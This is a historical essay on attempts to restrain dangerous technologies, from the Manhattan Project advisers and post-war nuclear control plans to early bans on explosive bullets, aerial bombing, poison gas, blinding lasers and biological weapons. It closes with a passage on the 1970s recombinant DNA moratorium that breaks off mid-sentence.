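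Bush was alarmed that Roosevelt had discussed post-war atomic policy with Churchill without consulting Stimson or him, and he thought that too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia. He could not say so with Cherwell in the room. On 30 September he and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum on the limits of secrecy and the need for international inspection. Burr (2005) includes it among the declassified records in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note. The State Department's edition of Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, records that Stimson had to ask the British for one.

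### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and had his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. In May, with his approval, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to study wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation. Its stated task did not include advising on whether to use the bomb. Its members were Stimson and his assistant George Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, one official each from the Navy and State departments, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, later said that the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes both Groves and Arthur Compton, who said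 that use of the bomb seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start.

Arthur Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi made up the scientific panel that advised the committee. On 31 May Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first. According to OSTI, the objections were that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the shock of surprise would be lost. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

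Compton returned to his laboratory in Chicago and briefed the staff on 2 June. Within nine days, a group under the physicist James Franck had written a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made two arguments against surprise use of the bomb, one for readers who thought international control was possible and one for readers who did not.

The Franck Report argued that international control, if possible, depended on trust, and that nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If control was impossible, the report warned, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration, so the United States should delay that demonstration for as long as it could. The United States was about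 to learn to turn common uranium and thorium into explosive material, which would give it a large stockpile in five or six years. Meanwhile, other countries would be working without knowing whether a bomb was possible.

The second argument also counts against the demonstration, since an explosion on an island would start an arms race as surely as one over a city. Franck and colleagues' argument that secrecy would not last was stronger. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. They also pointed out that the United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and that Americans told pollsters they would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war.

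Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with his own doubts attached. Military censors inked over parts of the report. The scientific panel considered a demonstration and reported its answer on 16 June. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. The government now had a technical judgement in favour of use from scientific advisers who disclaimed any authority to question the rest of the policy.

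The panel did agree with Franck's group and Bohr on telling other countries about the bomb before using it, and advised informing Russia, France and China. On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin at the coming Allied conference in Potsdam. Truman and Stimson had already discussed seeking Soviet concessions on Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in exchange for a partnership. In his diary Stimson had compared the American position to a "royal straight flush". At Potsdam, Byrnes and Churchill opposed any serious discussion of the bomb with Stalin. Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon, and by Truman's account Stalin wished him luck with it.

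### The petition of July 1945

That spring Szilard took a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it to Truman. According to Szilard, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July Szilard asked his colleagues to sign a petition instead. A version dated 3 July asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened the demand to win more support.

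In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger that first justified the work. They also warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bomb might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

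Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he controlled. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Ord says that Byrnes blocked the petition, apparently confusing it with the earlier memorandum. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller planned to collect signatures until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. At Oak Ridge, the army stopped the signing, saying that the text revealed the existence of a usable bomb.

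Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war, but some of those who left had moral objections and would have left anyway.

In a case study, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that to affect a decision reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) accepts only the weaker claim that advisers need to understand well the institutions they want to influence. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Bush sat on the policy group but still learned of Roosevelt's talks with Churchill only afterwards. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative on the Interim Committee, asked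 on 27 June for a preliminary warning to Japan and did not get one.

Historians disagree about whether even Truman really decided to use the bomb. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he did, choosing among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt, that the United States would use it. Robert Norris describes Truman's part as a decision not to override existing plans. The military order of 25 July fits Bernstein's and Norris's accounts, since it allowed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his express authority, and American presidents have kept that authority ever since.

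### The plans for international control

In the weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson changed his mind about using the bomb to press for changes in the Soviet system. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, urged a direct approach to Moscow instead. He retired ten days later. In December the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, to work out an American position. Acheson appointed a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist.

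The panel concluded that inspectors could not police a simple ban on atomic weapons. The same mines, reactors and separation plants serve power stations and bombs, so a country with a lawful industry could soon build a weapon, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, published in March 1946, therefore assigned every dangerous activity to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control uranium and thorium ore and run the plants that could make explosive material, while nations kept safer work such as research with radioactive isotopes. Violations would then be easy to recognise, because any government that mined uranium or built a separation plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead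 by seizing those on its soil. The United States would hand over its knowledge, and eventually its bombs, in stages.

Bohr thought the plan gave too little weight to openness. Oppenheimer noted, however, that American staff officers believed the plan would end all secret military installations.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch thought it lacked adequate means of enforcement and made two main additions. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Acheson objected that the additions were almost certain to make the Soviets refuse. They would also have done little to strengthen enforcement, since punishing a great power meant going to war with it whether or not it could cast a veto.

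Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all stocks within three months after it took effect. International control would be arranged later. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

The two plans put the steps in opposite orders. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory and give up independent work while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still know how to make them after the plan was fully carried out. On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan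 on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Aidinoff and Kaiser blame the plan's failure on mutual suspicion, which worsened in February 1946 with news that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Bernstein has argued that neither power would take the risks the other required. A study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quoted in a discussion of Langosco's post, concludes that better policymaking would probably not have helped and that success would have needed "radically different historical circumstances". There is a strong case that the plan had little chance, because Stalin had turned his own bomb programme into a crash effort in August 1945. It is harder to judge whether the approach Bohr wanted in 1944 would also have failed, because the Americans made their 1946 offer from the position he had warned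 against.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress settled domestic control while the United Nations was still debating international control. Scientists in the new Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied hard for civilian rather than military control, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 established it by creating the Atomic Energy Commission. But the Act also kept much of the army's secrecy. Whole categories of information about nuclear science and technology became "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they existed until an official reviewed and released them. Breit's wartime committee had relied on voluntary cooperation, whereas the Act could, in principle, classify the ideas of a physicist who had no clearance and no government money.

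The Act also ended collaboration with Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that it would continue in full after the war. It did not stop the Soviet Union, helped by wartime espionage, from testing its first bomb in 1949. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that excessive secrecy may even have sped up the arms race.

At home, officials used the rules against the people who had lobbied for the Act. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the House Committee on Un-American Activities used selective leaks and public hearings to accuse the Federation and several of its members of Communist sympathies. When the accused hired lawyers, the government often withheld relevant documents, citing national security. In the first decade after the war, the campaign hit young nuclear physicists harder than members of any other academic discipline. In 1954 the Commission held its own security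 hearing on Oppenheimer, who had chaired its main advisory committee, and revoked his clearance.

### How non-use became an expectation

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but in 1950 many people expected the United States to use one again, and no treaty forbade it. Within weeks of the outbreak of the Korean War, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that a senator and a congressman wanted to threaten North Korea with atomic attack unless it withdrew.

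The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this to a taboo, a sense that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong whatever their size or target. She argues that it grew out of revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that leaders obeyed it because they shared it or feared the reaction of people who did. Her strongest evidence is archival. During the Korean War one American official wrote that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve identical military results but that "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them.

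Deterrence offers a simpler explanation, that leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. It explains the crises between Washington and Moscow over Berlin and Cuba well, but is less convincing for wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Its defenders reply that such a country may have a nuclear ally, and that a leader may fear setting a precedent an enemy could later follow. Another explanation is that the weapons may not have been much use. In 1967 four physicists advising the Pentagon on Vietnam concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would gain the United States little and would leave its own bases exposed if the other side obtained some. In Korea all these motives favored restraint, so it is hard to tell from the records which one mattered most. Reid Pauly found in the records of Cold War wargames that the policymakers who took part worried about both retaliation and their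 reputation.

Survey experiments can separate the motives, at least among the public. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda target and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Support for the nuclear option rose with its advantage over the conventional one, and they found little sign of a taboo. In a 2017 experiment, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. About six in ten respondents approved, even when the strike would kill two million civilians. Later surveys found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although support fell as civilian deaths rose.

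Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and international law, and found that rules against targeting civilians did restrain people. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area. Because no civilians would be at risk, this is the best survey evidence for a taboo on the weapon itself. However, none of these respondents had to give the order, and the surveys are better evidence of what the public would let a leader do than of what a leader would decide.

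Recent debate about whether the norm is weakening centres on Russia's nuclear threats since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine and on more accurate weapons. The American B61-12 bomb has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield ones. Such bombs make nuclear use more likely if fear of enormous destruction has been holding leaders back, but less likely if enemies are deterred by threats they find believable. A true taboo should hold regardless of yield, but a norm based on protecting civilians might not hold when a strike would kill few of them.

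Other scholars argue that people continually dispute what the norm covers, so it does not simply stand or fall. An open challenge can strengthen a norm. In 2017, for example, 122 states dissatisfied with the slow pace of disarmament backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. But disputes can also change what a norm allows. Once drones could hit one person at little risk to the attacker, American officials defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared bystanders, and the norm against assassination loosened. An advocate of a small nuclear strike on an isolated silo could defend it in the same way.

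## Can a weapon be restricted before anyone has used it?

The norm against using nuclear weapons developed after the United States had destroyed two cities with them. Governments have sometimes tried to limit a weapon before anyone has used it. Ex ante regulation means rules on a weapon or practice that does not yet exist or that armies have not yet used widely.

Rules made before a weapon is used are hard to argue for because evidence is lacking. Campaigns against a weapon usually draw on public shock at what it has done to people, and an unused weapon has no victims. Governments that hope to benefit from it can dismiss the harm as speculation. Its military value is just as uncertain, so officers who expect it to be very effective cannot be proved wrong. Percy and Renic call these the normative and instrumental sides of the argument in *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025).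 They found surprisingly few cases in which anyone had tried to settle the argument in advance.

A weapon is also easier to restrict early, as Collingridge argued of young technologies in general, because no army has yet built its plans around it. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) surveyed weapons law from the crossbow to the cluster bomb and found that states accept limits more readily on weapons they have not deployed, though he calls the link tenuous.

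Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about whether to act early on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. A post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) quotes Brazil's warning of a "narrow historical window of opportunity". According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, governments were due to vote at the United Nations in 2026 on whether to continue their exploratory talks, negotiate a treaty or give up. By then such weapons were causing casualties daily in Ukraine.

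### Explosive bullets and balloons

In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit something hard. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an 1867 version also exploded on contact with something soft, which made it a weapon against people. Russia offered to give the bullet up if other states did, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. Its motives may have been mixed, since a ban would also keep the bullet out of other armies.

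The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this. By this reasoning, a weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim. The signatories therefore gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Their armies lost little, because ordinary artillery shells weigh more than that.

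Nineteen states signed, all of them European, and the agreement bound them only in wars with one another. Britain had insisted on that clause, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its empire.

The 1868 declaration's ban on explosive bullets has gone mostly unchallenged, and it also helped opponents of the expanding bullet. A British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making these bullets, which expanded inside the body, in the 1890s. Ministers told Parliament that they were lawful because they did not explode, but had more trouble with the charge that they violated the spirit of the declaration. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that a "savage" would keep charging after two or three ordinary bullets had gone through him. The other delegations outlawed expanding bullets anyway. Many of them expected the ban to hurt only Britain,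 which accepted it in 1907 because of the damage to its reputation.

The bullet's usefulness to Britain gave Britain's rivals a reason to support the ban. The usual view, by contrast, is that states give up only weapons they consider useless.

Russia also proposed the ban on bombing from the air. Balloons drifted, nobody could aim from them, and armies had used them only on a small scale. The delegates of 1899 accepted the ban for only five years because they thought a steerable, more accurate craft would soon arrive and did not want to rule it out.

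The ban expired in September 1905. When governments met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and thought they would gain from bombing. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported a second because it feared for its naval supremacy. The conference adopted a new declaration to last until a third peace conference, which never met. The new ban is formally still in force, but lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, notes that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya, and by the end of the First World War every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

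The expiry date made the first balloon ban possible, but it also meant that supporters had to win a second vote just as the weapon began to work. The ban lapsed when governments did not act to renew it. The gas declaration, adopted at the same conference, had no expiry date, so it stayed in force without another vote. A government that wanted to leave it had to give a year's written notice.

Percy and Renic argue that even the balloon ban had value, because later lawyers built on it. In 1907 the delegates also amended the rules of land warfare to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to include attacks from the air. A commission of jurists drafted fuller rules in 1923. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in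 1963. In 1977 a treaty set detailed rules for air attacks on land targets.

The 1977 treaty is weak evidence for the theory, because it might have come out of the experience of the Second World War regardless of what happened in 1899. If any later law can vindicate an early failure, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. Better evidence for it comes from 1915, when French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale. The French went ahead with the raid but defended it on the ground that the factories made poison gas, so they evidently felt that bombing needed an excuse.

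### Gas from The Hague to Ypres

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the powers agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, although no army had such a shell. Gas resembled poison, which custom had long forbidden in war and which the conference that adopted the declaration also banned in its regulations on land warfare. The ban on gas projectiles was unusually broad in that it protected soldiers in the field as well as civilians. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, conclude that delegates accepted it largely because they did not think it mattered much.

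Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval strategist who represented the United States, opposed the proposed ban on gas shells. He argued that since no gas shell existed, nobody could show that it would be inhumane or needlessly cruel. He said people had called every new weapon barbarous and had then adopted it. He also saw no logic in sparing men from gas when any navy could lawfully torpedo a ship at night and drown hundreds of sailors. The United States did not sign the ban.

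Mahan's first argument would rule out almost any restriction made before a weapon is used, because the evidence he wanted could come only from using it. His comparison with drowning was harder to answer. Germany made much the same argument in 1915, saying gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

The first chemical weapons used in the war were irritants. In 1914 French soldiers took to the front tear-gas cartridges developed for the police. That October the Germans fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that combined an irritant powder with shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not their sole object. The French hardly noticed the irritant. In January 1915 German tear-gas shells failed against the Russians because the liquid did not evaporate in the cold.

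The chemist Fritz Haber then suggested releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. Germany was short of shells, and its chemical industry already made chlorine in bulk. Cylinders also got around the declaration, since they were not projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards French and Algerian soldiers, who died or fled. The attack opened a gap of several kilometres in the line, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it.

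The declaration covered only gas projectiles, the one delivery method its drafters could imagine, and the first effective attack released gas from cylinders. The older ban on poison applied however the poison was delivered, but Germany did not accept that it covered gas. In peacetime, governments had settled a similar dispute over the dum-dum bullet by argument. In 1915 Britain responded with its own cylinder attack within five months, and both sides later fired gas shells, which the declaration plainly did cover. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone once a state outside it joined one of the belligerents, as the United States did in 1917.

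Watts cites estimates that up to 66 million gas shells were fired and more than a million soldiers were affected. Most writers therefore count the 1899 ban as a failure. Watts also reports a milder view, that the ban helped to delay the use of gas. But the delay lasted less than nine months, and both armies experimented with irritants during part of it.

### How a failed ban became a template

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, citing the earlier prohibition. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed a complete ban on using it first, and the delegates agreed. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats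 reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare".

Price and Tannenwald argue that governments would probably not have agreed on any ban between the wars without the Hague declaration, even though it had failed. The delegates in Washington thought they were reaffirming an existing rule, so there seemed little to dispute.

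A rival view is that the stigma against gas came after 1918. Watts attributes the new treaties to the horrors of the trenches. Price and Tannenwald themselves describe how peacetime lobbying added to the fear. American and British chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same predictions, and the campaign ended in demands for a ban, even though troops could protect themselves better against gas than against the First World War's other new weapons.

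Other weapons provide a rough test of Price's argument. Submarines and flamethrowers also horrified people during the war, but neither had been banned before, and governments never prohibited either outright. That supports Price. Bombing, however, had been banned earlier and still became routine. Watts would say that states keep weapons that work, and that gas never won a war. This explains why governments could give gas up, but not why they chose a complete ban over the narrower rule their own experts had offered. Hughes would have settled for the narrower rule if he had met stiff opposition, but he met little, probably because of the 1899 precedent.

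The major powers ratified the Geneva Protocol with reservations. France, for example, considered itself bound only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the rules. In practice this reduced the protocol to a promise not to use gas first. States could still make and store gas. US Senator David Reed objected that the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm. The United States did not ratify until 1975.

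Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, arguing that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, and Japan used it in China. The main belligerents did not use it against one another in the Second World War, and historians usually give three reasons: fear of retaliation, aversion reinforced by the protocol, and armies that were not ready for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald connect the last two, arguing that officers had less gas to use because they had never adopted it as a standard weapon, partly because it was illegal and disreputable. Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, since Japan could not have answered in kind, yet the United States did not use gas even against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective.

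The excuses countries gave for using gas also changed over the century. Germany defended it in 1915 as no worse than other weapons. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, did not admit it until the last year of the war, and then claimed a right of self-defence while endorsing the general rule against it. Using gas came to seem stranger the longer armies went without it. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the radio history programme BackStory, Price adds that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

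Iraq's chemical attacks led to a conference in Paris in 1989 and then to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. States that join may not develop, make or stockpile chemical weapons, must destroy those they have, and must admit inspectors. They may no longer use chemical weapons even in retaliation. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a large gas attack near Damascus. Price (2013) argued that the episode was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and governments reacted with outrage. But international investigators later found that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The government's denials are evidence that it recognised the taboo, but the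 taboo did not prevent the attack.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and engineers could see that a laser might also blind soldiers permanently. Sweden had already failed once to get a ban on blinding lasers when it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

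The ICRC had no victims of blinding lasers to show, so from 1989 to 1991 it held meetings of experts on how lasers damage the eye and how sudden blindness affects young adults. In 1994 it published a pamphlet, *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, to remind readers of the men blinded by gas in the First World War. Price uses the term grafting for this technique of linking a new weapon to one that people already condemn. The delegates of 1899 had done much the same when they treated gas as a kind of poison.

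In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and officials who had thought the problem was decades away began to take it seriously. Human Rights Watch lobbied in Washington. The Pentagon, which had resisted any limit, reversed its position that year and cancelled its research programme. In October governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to an existing convention on conventional weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 parties to the protocol as of July 2024.

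The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their rangefinders and target designators. Watts suggests that they also gave up little, because a laser needs a clear line of sight and can hit only what other direct-fire weapons can. Human Rights Watch had reported at least ten American laser weapons in development, but most seem to have been meant to disable optical sensors. Percy and Renic credit the ban with greatly reducing the harm from such weapons, but its effect is hard to judge because armies might have lost interest anyway.

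Comparing flechettes with expanding bullets did not get them banned. Flechettes are small steel darts that shells scatter in large numbers, and critics in the 1970s made the comparison because the darts can bend or break up inside the body. Every proposal for a ban failed, and the United States, the only state that admitted having flechettes, wanted to keep them. The United States phased them out by the 1980s, probably because cluster munitions did the same job better.

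### Biological weapons

In 1925, when few states had a usable biological weapon, the Geneva Protocol banned the use of germs in war. It did not stop Japan from spreading plague in China, or the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from building weapons programmes.

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, learned about the American programme in 1963 while advising the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory, he asked an officer why the United States wanted biological weapons. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a good reason not to develop them. A rich country with nuclear weapons gained little from a cheap way of killing on the same scale, and by perfecting one it would show poorer countries how to do it.

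Meselson helped organise a petition on chemical and biological weapons that about 5,000 scientists signed, and in 1969 he sent papers on the subject to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. By then the public was angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and about the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army testing ground in Utah, and the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the whole policy. Meselson was writing to a government that was still deciding what to do, unlike the officials Szilard and Bohr had tried to persuade.

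On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. According to a history by Jonathan Tucker, quoted by Percy and Renic, the administration had concluded that the weapons were of "limited tactical utility on the battlefield". However, large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could be effective over wide areas, so doubts about utility were only part of the case. Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and could therefore give up biological ones without asking other countries to do the same.

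Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and the American decision made one much easier to reach. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, states may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Inspectors would have faced the same problem that Acheson's consultants found with reactors, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The United States accepted the lack of inspections partly because it had already decided to give up the weapons, whatever other countries did.

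The convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the biologists meeting at Asilomar had left biological weapons off their agenda. By then the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that received states' ratifications, was expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Former participants have said that Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had really stopped their own programme.

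In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he took a team to the city and plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had already defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

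Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the convention in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

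## How did biologists halt their own experiments, and who wrote the rules that followed?

While diplomats were negotiating the ban on biological weapons, molecular biologists in the United States began to worry about accidents. Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting a stretch of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, often to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can pass between bacteria. A bacterium that takes up the combined molecule copies it whenever it divides, so one successful splice can supply as many copies of a gene as a biologist needs.

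### Janet Mertz's experiment

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. The laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. Mertz planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, so that the bacteria would copy the genes for study. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

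*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Mertz had thought about the wider implications. As an undergraduate, she had taken a class on how people might use gene manipulation for therapy, eugenics and war. She chose the project partly because it might help cancer research. She also thought putting DNA into a bacterium was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes".

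In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that bacteria able to live in people might carry the genes of a tumour virus, and he telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975, wrote the fullest account of what followed. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) quotes Pollack as calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists, and some told him that nobody should do certain experiments until they knew more. That autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

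Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, tried to limit access to his viruses instead. His hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus could reproduce unaided, and he wanted anyone who received samples to acknowledge the hazard and take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis the ways he could force him to hand over the samples. Lewis sent them the next month. The NIH later required outside researchers to sign an agreement before receiving such viruses, but some did not keep to it.

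Berg also organised a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. The hundred or so scientists there found no evidence that any virus they worked with caused cancer in people, but they disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. Francis Black of Yale said that the lives the research could save might justify five or ten deaths. Watson objected that the people who died might have had no part in the research.

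### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at specific points. Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA.

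With only half a day of the conference left, two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, within about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee and to publish their request. In their letter to the Academy, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" that might endanger laboratory workers and the public. Singer suggested that Berg chair the committee.

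By then Berg's restraint was having little effect on others. John Morrow, another of his students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. Other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Eleven scientists signed the letter that came out of the meeting, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

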